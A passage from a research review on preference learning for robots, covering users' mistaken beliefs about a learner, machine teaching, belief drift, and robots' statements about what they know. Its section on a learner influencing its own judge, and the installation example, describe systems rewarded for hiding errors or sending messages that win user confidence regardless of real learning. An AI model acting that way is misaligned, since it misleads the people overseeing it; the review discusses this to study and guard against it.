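Suppose the two features are holding the ball and being near it. Watching from the front camera, the user thinks every hand near the ball is holding it. A score of 5 then shows only that the two features are worth 5 together, so the learner can't tell how much being near the ball is worth on its own. A side view would reveal that value, and subtracting it from 5 would give the value of holding the ball. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the scores determine the value of every trajectory if the learner can build each real combination of features by adding and subtracting combinations that the user thinks they have seen.

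The theory assumes that users can give exact numerical scores and that the learner knows how they misread each clip. Lang and Forré suggest relaxing the second assumption with a less exact model of the user, perhaps built from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

### Separating what people want from what they believe

Answers alone often can't separate a user's values from their beliefs about the robot. Suppose two users of the dish robot both give stacking a weight of 3 and care about low carrying only because a fall from higher up might break a plate. The first values a broken plate at −20 and thinks that carrying the dishes high adds 5 percentage points to the risk. The second values it at −2 and thinks that carrying them high adds 50 percentage points. Low carrying is worth 1 to both users, so they have the same probability of giving each answer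 to every query about stacking and height.

If the true figure is 30 points, low carrying is worth 6 points to the first user and 0.6 to the second. When the robot can't do both, it should give up stacking for the first user but not for the second. The robot couldn't work out which user it has from these answers, however many it collected. A learner that estimates reward and belief together would have to rely on its starting assumptions, so if it considered 5 points more plausible than 50, it would treat both people as the first user.

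Gong and Zhang discuss a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner can't infer from people's behaviour both what they want and how they turn wants into choices unless it assumes something about one of them. They respond that their method takes how people plan as given and estimates only the reward and the beliefs. They accept that several combinations of reward and beliefs may still fit the ratings equally well, in which case the method relies on its starting assumptions to choose among them.

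Knowing the user's beliefs exactly would identify the two dish users, but it isn't always enough. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, the answers reveal only the average of their values. An average of 4 could mean that both are worth 4, or that success without suppressed errors is worth 0 and success with them is worth 8. In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues tested a learner that was given the user's beliefs. It found the best behaviour in three, while the standard learner found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the answers didn't determine the best behaviour.

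The most direct remedy is to ask about outcomes instead of actions that might lead to them. The dish robot could show one trajectory that stacks the dishes with a plate broken, and another that leaves them unstacked but intact. The first user would almost always choose the intact dishes. The second would choose the stack 73% of the time, since it is worth 3 − 2 = 1 point. Neither has to estimate the risk of breakage, because both can see whether a plate broke. If two clips end in exactly the same situation, the user's beliefs about what happens next affect both equally, so they don't change the comparison.

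The learner can also ask users what they believe. The spilling and slipping questions did this, but an answer of 4 on a five-point scale doesn't translate into a probability. Asking for percentages would be more useful, although people may not know what percentage they have in mind. Or the learner can tell users the true risk and repeat the query. At 30 points, the first dish user should switch to low carrying and the second should keep choosing the stack. Researchers can also try to teach people to answer as the response model assumes, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) did in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

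Tasks with a known goal provide another kind of evidence about users' beliefs. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used people's failed attempts at a spacecraft-landing game to infer how the players thought the controls worked. Because the researchers knew the players' goal, they could attribute systematic errors to mistaken beliefs. They then used the inferred beliefs to translate the players' commands into ones that would have the intended effect, and the players crashed less often. A home robot could similarly try to infer a user's beliefs from a task with an obvious goal, then use them to interpret the user's later answers.

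When users can't see everything the learner does, a developer can pay some of them to examine all of its behaviour and combine their answers with cheaper ones based on a partial view. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting users ask the learner about what they couldn't see, but this helps only if the learner answers truthfully.

An active learner won't necessarily query for any of this evidence, because its selection rule counts only uncertainty the learner already represents. The dish robot has features for stacking and height but none for a broken plate, and its response model contains no belief about risk. After enough consistent answers, it would be equally certain about both users, and its candidate queries would not include the one that could distinguish them.

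## When the user chooses the comparisons

A user who knows what they want can choose the comparisons instead of waiting for the robot to ask the right question. Someone worried about broken plates can show the robot two outcomes, one with a broken plate, and say which is better, even if the robot's own list of queries contains no such pair. Teaching this way can also be much faster than answering questions. But users can only pick useful comparisons if they know what the robot still has to learn, so their model of the learner affects every pair they choose.

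### Why teaching can be faster than asking

*Machine teaching* is the study of how a teacher who knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the teacher's advantage with a learner that has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. Each example is a number marked as above or below the cut-off. With random examples, the learner needs about 1,000 to find the cut-off to within 0.001. If it chooses its own questions, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs only about ten. A teacher needs two examples, one just below the cut-off and one just above, however precise the answer has to be.

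A perfect teacher never needs more examples than a learner that asks questions. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* by pointing out that a teacher could present the same questions and answers that led the learner to succeed, so the shortest possible lesson needs no more examples than the learner used.

Comparisons can give the user the same advantage. Suppose the dish robot's user gives stacking a weight of 3 and low carrying a weight of 1, and never makes mistakes. Only the ratio of the weights then affects the answers, so the robot can represent the user's goal as an angle. At 0° only stacking matters, at 90° only low carrying matters, and at 180° the user cares only about *not* stacking. The true angle is about 18°. The robot starts out knowing that the user likes low carrying but not whether the user likes stacking,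 so it treats every angle from 0° to 180° as equally likely.

The robot's best query compares two trajectories at the same height, only one of which stacks the dishes. Either answer halves the range of possible angles and provides one bit, the most a learner can expect from a pair. The user can do better by showing the robot A (stacked but carried high) and B (carried low but unstacked), and saying that A is better. The robot learns that stacking matters more than low carrying, which leaves only the angles from 0° to 45°. This rules out three quarters of the possibilities and so provides two bits.

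The robot would not have chosen this pair. It would have given answer B a probability of three quarters, and B removes only a quarter of the range, so the expected gain would have been 0.81 bits. The user can choose the pair because they know the answer will be the less likely and more informative one.

Mirenzi and Admoni show that a user can always remove at least half of the remaining possibilities if the right pairs are available. If the user likes two options equally, a tiny improvement to either one will make the user prefer it. The user can therefore choose the outcome of the comparison, and one of the two outcomes removes at least half of the remaining possibilities.

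### What people do when they choose

Suh and colleagues gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a version of the cut-off task. Participants had to teach a robot that they would pay up to $19,000 for a car, in a price range from $10,000 to $30,000. Two examples are enough to teach this, $19,000 as acceptable and $19,001 as unacceptable. A learner that chose which prices to ask about needed 14 answers.

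The analysis included 38 people who chose their own examples and labelled them all correctly. Of these, 32% gave exactly the two examples needed, 29% gave more, and 39% stopped before the robot could have identified the limit. Participants' comments suggest that some had a mistaken model of the robot. Several thought it needed a typical acceptable price as well as the limit. Others tried to teach it a lowest acceptable price, although the instructions described only one limit.

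Choosing examples also took more effort than labelling them. In a harder version of the task, with both a lower and an upper limit, people gave 17.3 answers a minute when the robot chose the prices and 2.8 when they chose the prices themselves. The total time was similar (63 seconds against 56.5), even though 59% of the people who chose for themselves stopped too early. Counting examples therefore overstates the effort a user saves by teaching.

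Suh and colleagues also tested a combination of the two approaches. The user could offer up to two examples for the single limit, and then the robot asked questions until only one possibility remained. Half the participants taught it perfectly with two examples, and the average was 6.6. Even if both examples were useless, the total could not exceed 16. This arrangement prevents a user who overestimates the robot from ending the lesson too soon.

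### What the user has to know about the learner

The best example for one learner can be the wrong one for another. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that fits a straight line through the origin. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, a teacher can teach it a slope of 2 by showing a single point at $x = 1$, $y = 2$. Ridge regression, a common variant, adds a penalty that shrinks the slope towards zero. With a penalty of 1, the same point would produce a slope of 1, and the teacher would have to show $y = 4$ to get a slope of 2. A teacher who showed $y = 4$ to a least squares learner by mistake would teach it a slope of 4.

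*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) analyses mistakes about what the learner believes and about how it updates, which match the two parts of a user's model. The learner gives each hypothesis a score and multiplies that score by $1 - \eta$ whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis, so $\eta$ is its learning rate. The teacher tries to choose the fewest examples that will bring the learner's error down to $\epsilon$.

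If the teacher's estimates of the starting scores are too low by at most a fraction $\delta_1$ or too high by at most a fraction $\delta_2$, the learner's final error is at most

$$\epsilon\,\frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}.$$

If the estimates are up to 20% too low or too high, the learner's error is at most 1.5 times what the teacher intended. No such limit applies to mistakes about the learning rate. Devidze and colleagues prove that, for a mistake of any size, there are tasks on which the learner ends up with an error of at least one half. In their experiments, this happened mainly because the teacher misjudged when to stop. A teacher who thinks one contradiction eliminates a hypothesis, when it only lowers the score by 10%, might stop far too early.

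The result about starting beliefs has a limit too. If the teacher thinks the learner has completely ruled out a hypothesis that the learner still considers possible, $\delta_1$ is 1 and the formula gives no guarantee. This happens when a user leaves something out because the robot seems to know it already.

Much of the theory avoids these problems by assuming that the teacher knows the learner perfectly. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*, also assume that the learner reports its current hypothesis after every example. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, prove that a teacher who doesn't know which hypotheses the learner considers, and can't interact with it, can do no better than provide random examples, though interaction makes efficient teaching possible again.

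### Measuring drift in bits

Mirenzi and Admoni study a user who understands how the robot learns but has not seen some of its training. Suppose one member of a household shows the dish robot that A is better than B while another member is out. The robot has now narrowed the possible angles to between 0° and 45°, but the absent user thinks the range is still 0° to 180°.

Write $R_b$ for the set of possibilities that the robot still considers and $R_h$ for the set that the user thinks it considers. The drift is

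$$D = \log_2 \frac{|R_h|}{|R_b|},$$

where the bars stand for the size of each set. In the example, $D = \log_2(180/45) = 2$ bits, exactly the amount that the robot learned while the user was away.

To see what drift costs, suppose the user shows the robot a new pair. Let $K$ be the set of possibilities that agree with the user's preference, $i_h$ the number of bits the user expects the pair to provide, and $i_b$ the number it really provides. The fraction of possibilities that the user expects to survive is $2^{-i_h}$. Because everything in $R_b$ is also in $R_h$,

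$$2^{-i_h} = \frac{|R_h \cap K|}{|R_h|} \;\ge\; \frac{|R_b \cap K|}{|R_h|} = \frac{|R_b \cap K|}{|R_b|}\cdot\frac{|R_b|}{|R_h|} = 2^{-i_b}\,2^{-D}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$i_b \ge i_h - D.$$

A pair can therefore fall short of the user's expectations by at most the drift. It can also exceed them, as the table shows for two pairs the returning user might choose.

| Pair, with the better option first | Bits the user expects | Bits the robot gains |
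|---|---|---|
| Stacked and high, over unstacked and low | 2.00 | 0 |
| Unstacked and low, over a quarter stacked and high | 0.12 | 0.54 |

If these are the only pairs available, the returning user chooses the first and teaches the robot nothing. A user who knew what the robot had learned would choose the other and teach it 0.54 bits. Drift can't lead to a more informative choice, because both users choose from the same list and the informed user always picks the pair that provides the most bits.

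The formula becomes less useful as drift accumulates. If several people have taught the robot different things, the drift may be much larger than the number of bits in any single pair. The formula then gives no guarantee, although the pair may still provide most of the information the user expected.

It also covers only users who underestimate the robot. Someone who overestimates it believes that the robot has ruled out possibilities it still considers, so $R_b$ is no longer contained in $R_h$ and the proof fails. The people who stopped too early in the car-price experiment probably overestimated the robot.

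### How a statement from the robot reduces drift

Mirenzi and Admoni track drift as a running total. A pair that the user did not see increases the drift by the number of bits the robot learned from it. A pair that the user shows changes the drift by $i_b - i_h$, the difference between what the robot learned and what the user expected it to learn. The robot can also reduce the drift with an *understanding statement*, a message in which it tells the user what it knows. In their system, the statement is a pair of trajectories in which the robot marks the one it believes the user prefers as better. If every possibility the robot still considers agrees with the statement, the drift falls by the number of bits the statement removes from the user's model.

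They compare two ways of choosing the statement. A *mean statement* summarises the robot's average belief and ignores what the user thinks. The average angle in the example is 22.5°, so the robot would show that stacking the dishes and carrying them slightly lower is better than doing neither. This rules out every angle more than 90° from the average, leaving the user with the range from 0° to 112.5°. A *targeted statement* removes as much as possible from the robot's estimate of the user's model while remaining consistent with everything the robot believes. Here the robot would show that A is better than B.

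The table shows the record for the returning user. The last three rows are alternatives that could follow the missed lesson. The angles are chosen to reproduce the figures in Mirenzi and Admoni's two-feature illustration.

| Event | What the robot considers | What the user thinks it considers | Drift (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User leaves, fully informed | 0° to 180° | 0° to 180° | 0 |
| Someone else teaches A over B | 0° to 45° | 0° to 180° | 2.00 |
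| Robot makes a mean statement | 0° to 45° | 0° to 112.5° | 1.32 |
| Robot makes a targeted statement | 0° to 45° | 0° to 45° | 0 |
| User teaches A over B again | 0° to 45° | 0° to 45° | 0 |

The mean statement removes 0.68 bits of drift, which is not enough to change the user's next choice. The user would still expect 1.32 bits from teaching A over B, compared with 0.19 from the more useful pair. Repeating A over B updates the user's model just as well as the targeted statement does, but it wastes a turn.

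How well a targeted statement works depends on how accurately the robot estimates the user's model. If the user has forgotten a pair they taught or misunderstood an earlier statement, the robot may correct a mistake the user hasn't made.

Removing drift does not guarantee better learning either. Mirenzi and Admoni measure learning by *alignment*, the average cosine of the angle between the weights the robot considers possible and the true weights. It is 1 when the robot has exactly the right answer. Each pair raises alignment by

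$$(2^{i_b} - 1)\,Q,$$

where $Q$ is the alignment before the comparison minus the average alignment of the possibilities it removes. Teaching A over B for the first time raises the dish robot's alignment from 0.20 to 0.97. The 0.54-bit pair then *lowers* it very slightly, from 0.972 to 0.969, because the possibilities it removes are closer to the truth, on average, than the ones that remain. The ledger cannot predict whether less drift will lead to faster learning, so Mirenzi and Admoni turned to simulations.

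### What the simulations found

The simulated robot had to learn between 10 and 30 weights. In one condition, it chose its own queries and a simulated user answered them. In the others, four simulated users took turns choosing pairs, with two rounds per turn. One group of users always knew exactly what the robot believed. In another, each user knew only about the pairs they had personally taught the robot. Two more groups also received a mean or a targeted statement at the start of each turn. Mirenzi and Admoni averaged the results over 50 trials and counted the rounds needed to reach an alignment of 0.8.

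The number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of weights, so they report it as rounds per dimension. The last column applies these rates to a task with 20 weights.

| Who chooses the pairs | Rounds per dimension | Rounds for 20 weights |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 | 32 |
| Perfectly informed users | 0.8 | 16 |
| Users without statements | 1.1 | 22 |
| Users with targeted statements | 0.95 | 19 |

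Perfectly informed users taught the robot about twice as fast as it could learn from its own queries. Drift removed about three eighths of that advantage, and targeted statements restored half of what was lost. Mean statements helped with 10 weights, but with 20 or more they were no better than no statements, and sometimes slightly worse. A mean statement rules out only possibilities that are more than 90° from the robot's average belief, and a user who already has a roughly correct picture of the robot has few of these left.

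Even users without statements taught the robot faster than it learned by asking, so drift reduced the advantage of teaching but did not reverse it. However, these users never made mistakes, knew the true weights exactly and could calculate how much each pair would remove from the belief they attributed to the robot, which people can't do in their heads. They could also construct a pair for any direction in the space of weights, but real tasks may not offer such pairs.

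### The study with people

Mirenzi and Admoni then ran an online study with 101 people, not counting five they excluded for taking too long. Participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They could see a picture of the correct arrangement. They dragged the objects into two arrangements and marked one as better.

Each session had 16 rounds, and participants and a simulated co-teacher alternated every two rounds. The co-teacher always had access to the robot's beliefs. A screen hid its lessons from participants, so they knew the robot had learned something but not what. Each participant completed one session without statements, one with mean statements and one with targeted statements. In the sessions with statements, the robot showed participants a statement before each of their rounds, and they had to put it into their own words or say they were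 unsure.

The results include the robot's final alignment and the *regret drop*, which is how much the robot's regret fell during the participant's own rounds. Effect sizes are in standard deviations of the difference between each participant's two sessions.

| Comparison | Effect on final alignment | Effect on regret drop |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted statements against none | 0.30 (p = 0.006) | 0.24 (p = 0.038) |
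| Targeted against mean statements | 0.24 (p = 0.018) | 0.07 (p = 0.476) |

These effects are small. If the differences between sessions were normally distributed, an effect of 0.30 would mean that about 62% of people did better with targeted statements than without any, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Final alignment also includes what the robot learned from the co-teacher, which responded perfectly to whatever the participant had taught. Regret drop is a better measure of the participant's own contribution, and by that measure targeted statements were not significantly better than mean statements. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that targeted statements help people teach, but only weak evidence that aiming a statement at the user's mistake works better than summarising the robot's belief.

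Participants also rated how much they thought the robot had learned about each object, but Mirenzi and Admoni do not report the results. Those ratings could have shown whether the statements made participants' models of the robot more accurate. Without them, we cannot rule out that the statements helped in another way, such as by showing people a useful pair to copy.

The study included two other sessions in which the robot chose its own queries, but the analysis excludes them. The finding that teaching takes about half as many rounds as asking therefore comes only from simulations. The drift also had a single artificial source, a hidden co-teacher. People may misjudge a robot that only they have taught, and the study did not test whether statements would help in that case.

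### Choosing from what the robot has done

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing with people whether letting users choose the comparisons produces a better learner. Its interface arranges clips of a simulated robot's behaviour by similarity on a circular chart. Users can select two groups of clips and say which is better, and lines on the chart suggest comparisons that the reward model is uncertain about.

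Simulated users who chose their own groups of clips to compare produced a 69% higher average reward than those who answered standard pairwise queries. But comparing groups yields several preferences at once, so the two methods received different amounts of feedback. When the researchers gave each method the same number of preferences, the average normalised reward was 0.92 for user-chosen groups and 0.58 for learner-chosen pairs, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.078). The simulated users also chose groups using each group's true average reward, which a person could only estimate by watching the clips.

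Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning then used both interfaces to train a one-legged robot to hop. With the new interface, they gave 87% more preferences in the same time, and the robot's average reward was 1,043 instead of 648. The sample was too small for the researchers to claim a significant difference. The researchers had asked participants to follow the system's suggestions two thirds of the time, so most of the comparisons were not entirely the user's choice. Participants rated the new interface as more efficient but harder to use. The person who trained the best robot said it allowed a better choice of clips but was "more cognitively demanding".

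## Ways to correct the user's model

Suppose again that the dish robot's user wrongly thinks the robot has already learned to stack, and so judges every pair on height alone. The robot could try to correct the user's model by saying that it is still unsure about stacking. Alternatively, the designers could tell users to weigh everything they can see in the two options, whatever they think the robot knows. If users follow this instruction, their beliefs about the robot no longer affect their answers, and they answer literally, as the response model assumes.

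Neither remedy has to work every time, because the robot's estimate still moves toward the truth on average if at least 38% of answers are literal and the rest ignore stacking.

### A learner that tracks what its teacher thinks

Mirenzi and Admoni's robot told users what it had learned from other people, but users can also misunderstand a robot that only they have taught. In a 2025 proposal, Callaghan and colleagues explain how this can happen when a robot chooses its messages only to get useful information from the teacher. It may repeat a message, as if it had learned nothing from the last example, or comment on something the teacher has not reached yet. The teacher may then go back over things the robot already knows.

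Their 2026 study tests a solution in a card-sorting game. Each card has a colour, fill, number and shape, with three possible values for each. The rule is based on one feature and assigns one of its values to each of two bins. If red belongs in bin 1 and blue in bin 2, green cards can go in either. The teacher knows the rule and places one card at a time, and the learner replies with a short message about what it believes. Teachers in this game don't compare pairs or express preferences of their own, so the results apply only indirectly to preference queries.

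The green cards make the game harder than it looks. There are 24 possible rules, and four well-chosen cards can eliminate all but the right one, but two of them must be green, one in each bin. A teacher who places only red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2 always leaves at least three rules possible, because the learner never sees that green cards can go in both.

Callaghan and colleagues attribute this habit to the *representativeness heuristic*, the tendency to judge things by how closely they resemble a typical case. Red and blue cards seem like the obvious examples because they resemble the rule. The researchers also model *confirmation bias*, which leads teachers in this game to expect every message to be about the rule they are teaching.

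The learner has a second-order theory of mind, so it reasons about what the teacher thinks it believes. It assigns probabilities to the possible rules and to several models of the teacher, some more prone to these biases than others. After each card, the learner updates its belief about the rule and works out how a teacher fitting each model would expect that belief to change. It then raises the probability of the models that predicted the card. A long run of red and blue cards therefore makes the more biased models more probable.

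By default, the learner sends a *confidence statement*, which begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if" and names a feature of the rule that would be useful to settle. Without the opening phrase, a message that red belongs in bin 1 might sound certain even when the learner hasn't ruled out a rule about diamonds. When the learner detects that the teacher has a mistaken belief, it adds an *understanding statement*. For example, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to know the rule is about colour, but that the rule could still be about shape.

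A score determines when the learner does this. Let $b(\phi)$ be the probability the learner gives to a feature $\phi$ of the rule, $\hat h_m(\phi)$ the probability that teacher model $m$ thinks it gives, and $p(m)$ the probability of that model. In simplified form, the score is

$$b(\phi)\sum_m p(m)\,\hat h_m(\phi)\,\bigl|\,b(\phi) - \hat h_m(\phi)\,\bigr|.$$

The learner sends the statement if the score exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose by experiment. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is about colour, and is sure that the teacher believes the learner's estimate is 95%. The score is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.20. If the teacher believed the estimate was 25%, the gap would still be 0.35, but the score would be only 0.05. The formula therefore prioritises correcting teachers who overestimate the learner's probability.

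### The study with card-sorting teachers

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, after excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. Each participant taught three learners, in varying order, and could earn up to an extra dollar for stopping as soon as a learner knew the rule.

One of the three learners used understanding statements. The other two had no model of the teacher and sent only confidence statements. To keep the amount of feedback similar, the *matched* learner sent two confidence statements whenever the detection method would have triggered an understanding statement, and the *random* learner sent two at random times. The main measure was how informative each card was compared with the best card the teacher could have placed.

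| Measure | Learner with understanding statements, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Informativeness of the card after two statements | Higher than matched (p < 0.0025) and random (p < 0.003) |
| Informativeness of the card after one statement | Higher than random (p < 0.0006), no significant difference from matched |
| Cards placed per session | Fewer than matched (p < 0.044), but the overall test was not significant (p < 0.082) |
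| Attempts to end the session | Slightly fewer, not significant (p < 0.10) |
| Extra cards after the learner knew the rule | No significant difference |
| Time per card and per session | No significant difference |
| Rated usefulness of feedback | 3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others (p < 0.005) |
| Confidence in understanding what the learner knew | 2.90, against 2.45 (matched) and 2.66 (random), not significant |
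| Relevance of feedback, other confidence ratings, pleasantness, ease of teaching | No significant difference |

This is good evidence that understanding statements lead people to choose better examples. The comparison with the matched learner shows that the content of the statements mattered, since both learners sent two statements in the same circumstances.

The evidence that the statements corrected what people believed about the learner is weaker. Participants who tried to end a session too early had overestimated the learner, and those who kept placing cards after it knew the rule had underestimated it. The statements did not significantly change how often either happened. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, and many participants found the learners equally easy to teach or couldn't tell them apart. The researchers suggest that people taught one learner better without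 realizing it.

### Feedback based on what the teacher meant

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) proposes a score for the mismatch between how people try to teach a robot and how it actually learns. In an online study, three groups of 50 people taught a virtual robot the concepts behind a puzzle on a 3×3 grid. They had up to 25 turns, and after every fifth turn the robot filled in the grid using what it had learned. One group received feedback that accounted for what they had been trying to teach.

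The researchers expected this feedback to make people better teachers and to help them understand how to teach the robot. They report better teaching in the group that received it, though they used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant effect in the predicted direction. Participants' own ratings showed no gain in understanding and suggest that people found the task frustrating and the feedback hard to understand.

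In both studies, feedback improved people's teaching without clearly improving their understanding of what the learner knew. Perhaps the messages only prompted people to try a different example. That would help users who choose their own comparisons, but it might do little for someone who only answers queries and needs an accurate idea of what the robot knows.

### Training people to answer as the learner assumes

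Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer queries rather than the information they get from the learner. Participants compared short clips of a delivery van on a grid. The van typically loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers taught all participants these rewards before asking for their preferences.

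Researchers wanted people's answers to fit either the usual response model, which is based on the points scored in each clip, or the regret model, which is based on how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. Suppose a van starts five moves from its destination. In one clip it drives three moves toward the destination and scores −3. In the other it drives three moves away to reach a coin and scores −2. The points model predicts that people will prefer the second clip because it has the higher score. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the first, because the van can then finish with a total of 45 points, compared with 40 after the second.

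The researchers first displayed each clip's points or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. This was only a proof of concept, because a real learner would not have the reward function needed to calculate the number. In a separate experiment, they used practice and feedback to train people to calculate one of the two measures and base their answers on it. They also tried changing only the question, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making" instead of which path people preferred.

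Two follow-up experiments made the conditions harder. One trained people on the van and then asked for their preferences about a spaceship with different rewards. The other tested rewording in a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. The random exits make a third model possible, the *expected-outcome* model, which scores a clip by where the van is at the end as well as by the quality of its decisions. The researchers compare this to a lottery, where winning is better than losing even if buying the ticket was a mistake.

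The table shows how often people's answers matched the target model, and whether the intervention significantly improved the fit.

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention, control) | Match in control group | Match after intervention | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Points | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Displayed numbers | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
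| Training | Points | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Points | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Rewording | Points | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Rewording | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Rewording, with random tunnels | Expected outcome | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
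| Rewording, with random tunnels | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

Training had a large effect when it taught people to count points, which they don't seem to do naturally. Training them to use regret had less effect, probably because most answers already fitted that model. The tests treat each answer as independent, although each person gave about 50, so the p-values are probably too small. Most groups had only nine or ten people, so individual differences could explain some of the smaller effects.

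Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In the version with tunnels, the question meant to encourage the expected-outcome model instead made answers fit the regret model significantly better. Designers therefore need to test a new question before relying on it.

Getting people's answers to fit the model better usually led to a better learned reward function. The researchers judged that the intervention helped the learner reach near-optimal behaviour more often in eight of the ten comparisons. Training people to count points on the original task was an exception. The researchers attribute this to having too few pairs in which one clip ended early, which the points model needs, and the results improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind. Regret training on the new task counted among the eight successes even though it hadn't changed how well people's answers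 fitted the model, so chance may explain some of the improvement.

None of these interventions addressed what users think the learner already knows, but they suggest that designers could train people to ignore such beliefs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite a finding by Lauren Treiman and colleagues that people sometimes override their own judgment when they think their answers will train an AI system. The experiments did not include an instruction to answer literally, which would target this behaviour directly.

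### Whether this changes what people say they want

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that researchers can tell people how to express their preferences and still discover what those preferences are, because the interventions leave a person's reward function alone and change only how the person turns it into an answer. They also consider whether training just taught participants the game's rewards more thoroughly. If so, they argue, the group that best understood the rewards should have given the answers that fitted every response model most closely. Instead, the answers that fitted each model most closely generally came from the people whom the researchers had steered toward it.

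This answers the second concern well but the first only partly. The researchers assigned the reward function, so the experiments could not have detected a change in what participants themselves wanted. Some participants also doubted the rule they were following. When asked to rate how often they agreed with it on a seven-point scale, those trained to count points averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use regret.

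Following an unfamiliar rule need not distort the result if the learner interprets the answers by the same rule. A survey can ask what people spent last week even if last week was unusual, provided no one treats the figure as their normal spending. Distortion arises if developers later treat answers about immediate outcomes as overall judgments, or if people can't apply the rule accurately to their own goals. Asking users to answer literally carries less of this risk because they report the preference they already have.

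### What correction costs

Training takes time and can be tiring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people without training finished in about half the time. Based on payments at $15 an hour, training added roughly 15 minutes. In the experiment with the new task, people trained to use regret found it harder to focus than people trained to count points (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and were less confident that they could work out the measure (4.6 against 6.0).

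Messages from the learner take less time than training at first, but the user has to keep reading them. An understanding statement of about 20 words takes roughly five seconds to read, which is as long as the contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues spent on an entire query. Fifteen minutes of training takes as long as reading 180 such messages. Messages therefore take far less time for a user who answers 20 queries, but training takes less time for an annotator who answers thousands if its effect lasts, which these short experiments did not test.

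Instructions don't work for everyone either. In the first rewording experiment, the researchers discarded data from 33 of 60 people because they misunderstood the game or failed to pay attention. The control group lost a similar share, so the new wording was not the cause. A company could exclude such annotators, but a household robot has to learn from whoever owns it.

A learner can also misjudge what its user thinks. In one simulation by Callaghan and colleagues, an unbiased teacher was teaching that diamonds belonged in bin 1. After five cards, the learner told the teacher that they seemed to be teaching that squiggles belonged there, though diamonds were still possible. The mistake did little harm because the message mentioned the right answer, but a real user might have wondered what they had done wrong.

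Such errors are likely to be more common outside a card game. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help. The answers varied widely. Some would praise good behaviour or show the robot what to do, and others would give it a map of the room. Some would deliberately do nothing, to encourage independence or to see whether the robot had learned. A learner that models only two biases could easily mistake this last group for people who think their work is finished.

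### A learner that influences its own judge

A message that changes what the user thinks of the robot also affects when the user stops checking it. People can form a favourable opinion of a robot on very little evidence. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on human-robot teaching. In some studies, the robot learned nothing from the interaction, but its scripted movements, gaze and responses made it seem to adapt. Teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it, but this had no effect on its later behaviour.

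An honest message can improve the user's judgment. If the dish robot has wrongly concluded that the user dislikes stacking, stating that conclusion gives the user a chance to object. But if developers train a learner to win approval or finish sessions quickly, they could reward messages that make users confident whether or not the robot has learned the task. Lang and colleagues describe similar incentives, which can reward a system for hiding its errors.

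The learner in the card game had no such incentive, because it chose its statements by a fixed formula based on its actual beliefs. But the researchers designed the statements to change what teachers did next, and this apparently worked without most people noticing. That was harmless because everyone had the same rule to teach. With preferences, the user's answers are the main evidence of what the user wants, so if a message influences those answers, its effect can go undetected.

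A developer can limit this risk by generating messages from the same beliefs that control the robot's behaviour, and by letting users watch it perform the whole task before they accept that it is ready. The robot could also omit its messages from randomly chosen queries. If users answered those queries differently, the developer could investigate whether the messages were correcting a misunderstanding or steering users toward the robot's existing beliefs.

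### One household or thousands of annotators

For one person teaching a robot at home, messages from the robot are the better choice. The robot has a record of what this person has taught it and what it has shown them, which gives it some basis for estimating what they think it knows. The user can also check the messages against what the robot does. Statements of what the robot understands are particularly useful when users choose their own examples, since even a literal user needs to know what is left to teach. These statements can work alongside queries that reveal what the robot has learned and a response model that allows for strategic answers. Until studies show that a robot can reliably detect its user's mistakes, the safest message is a short, plain report of what the robot is confident about and what it is unsure of.

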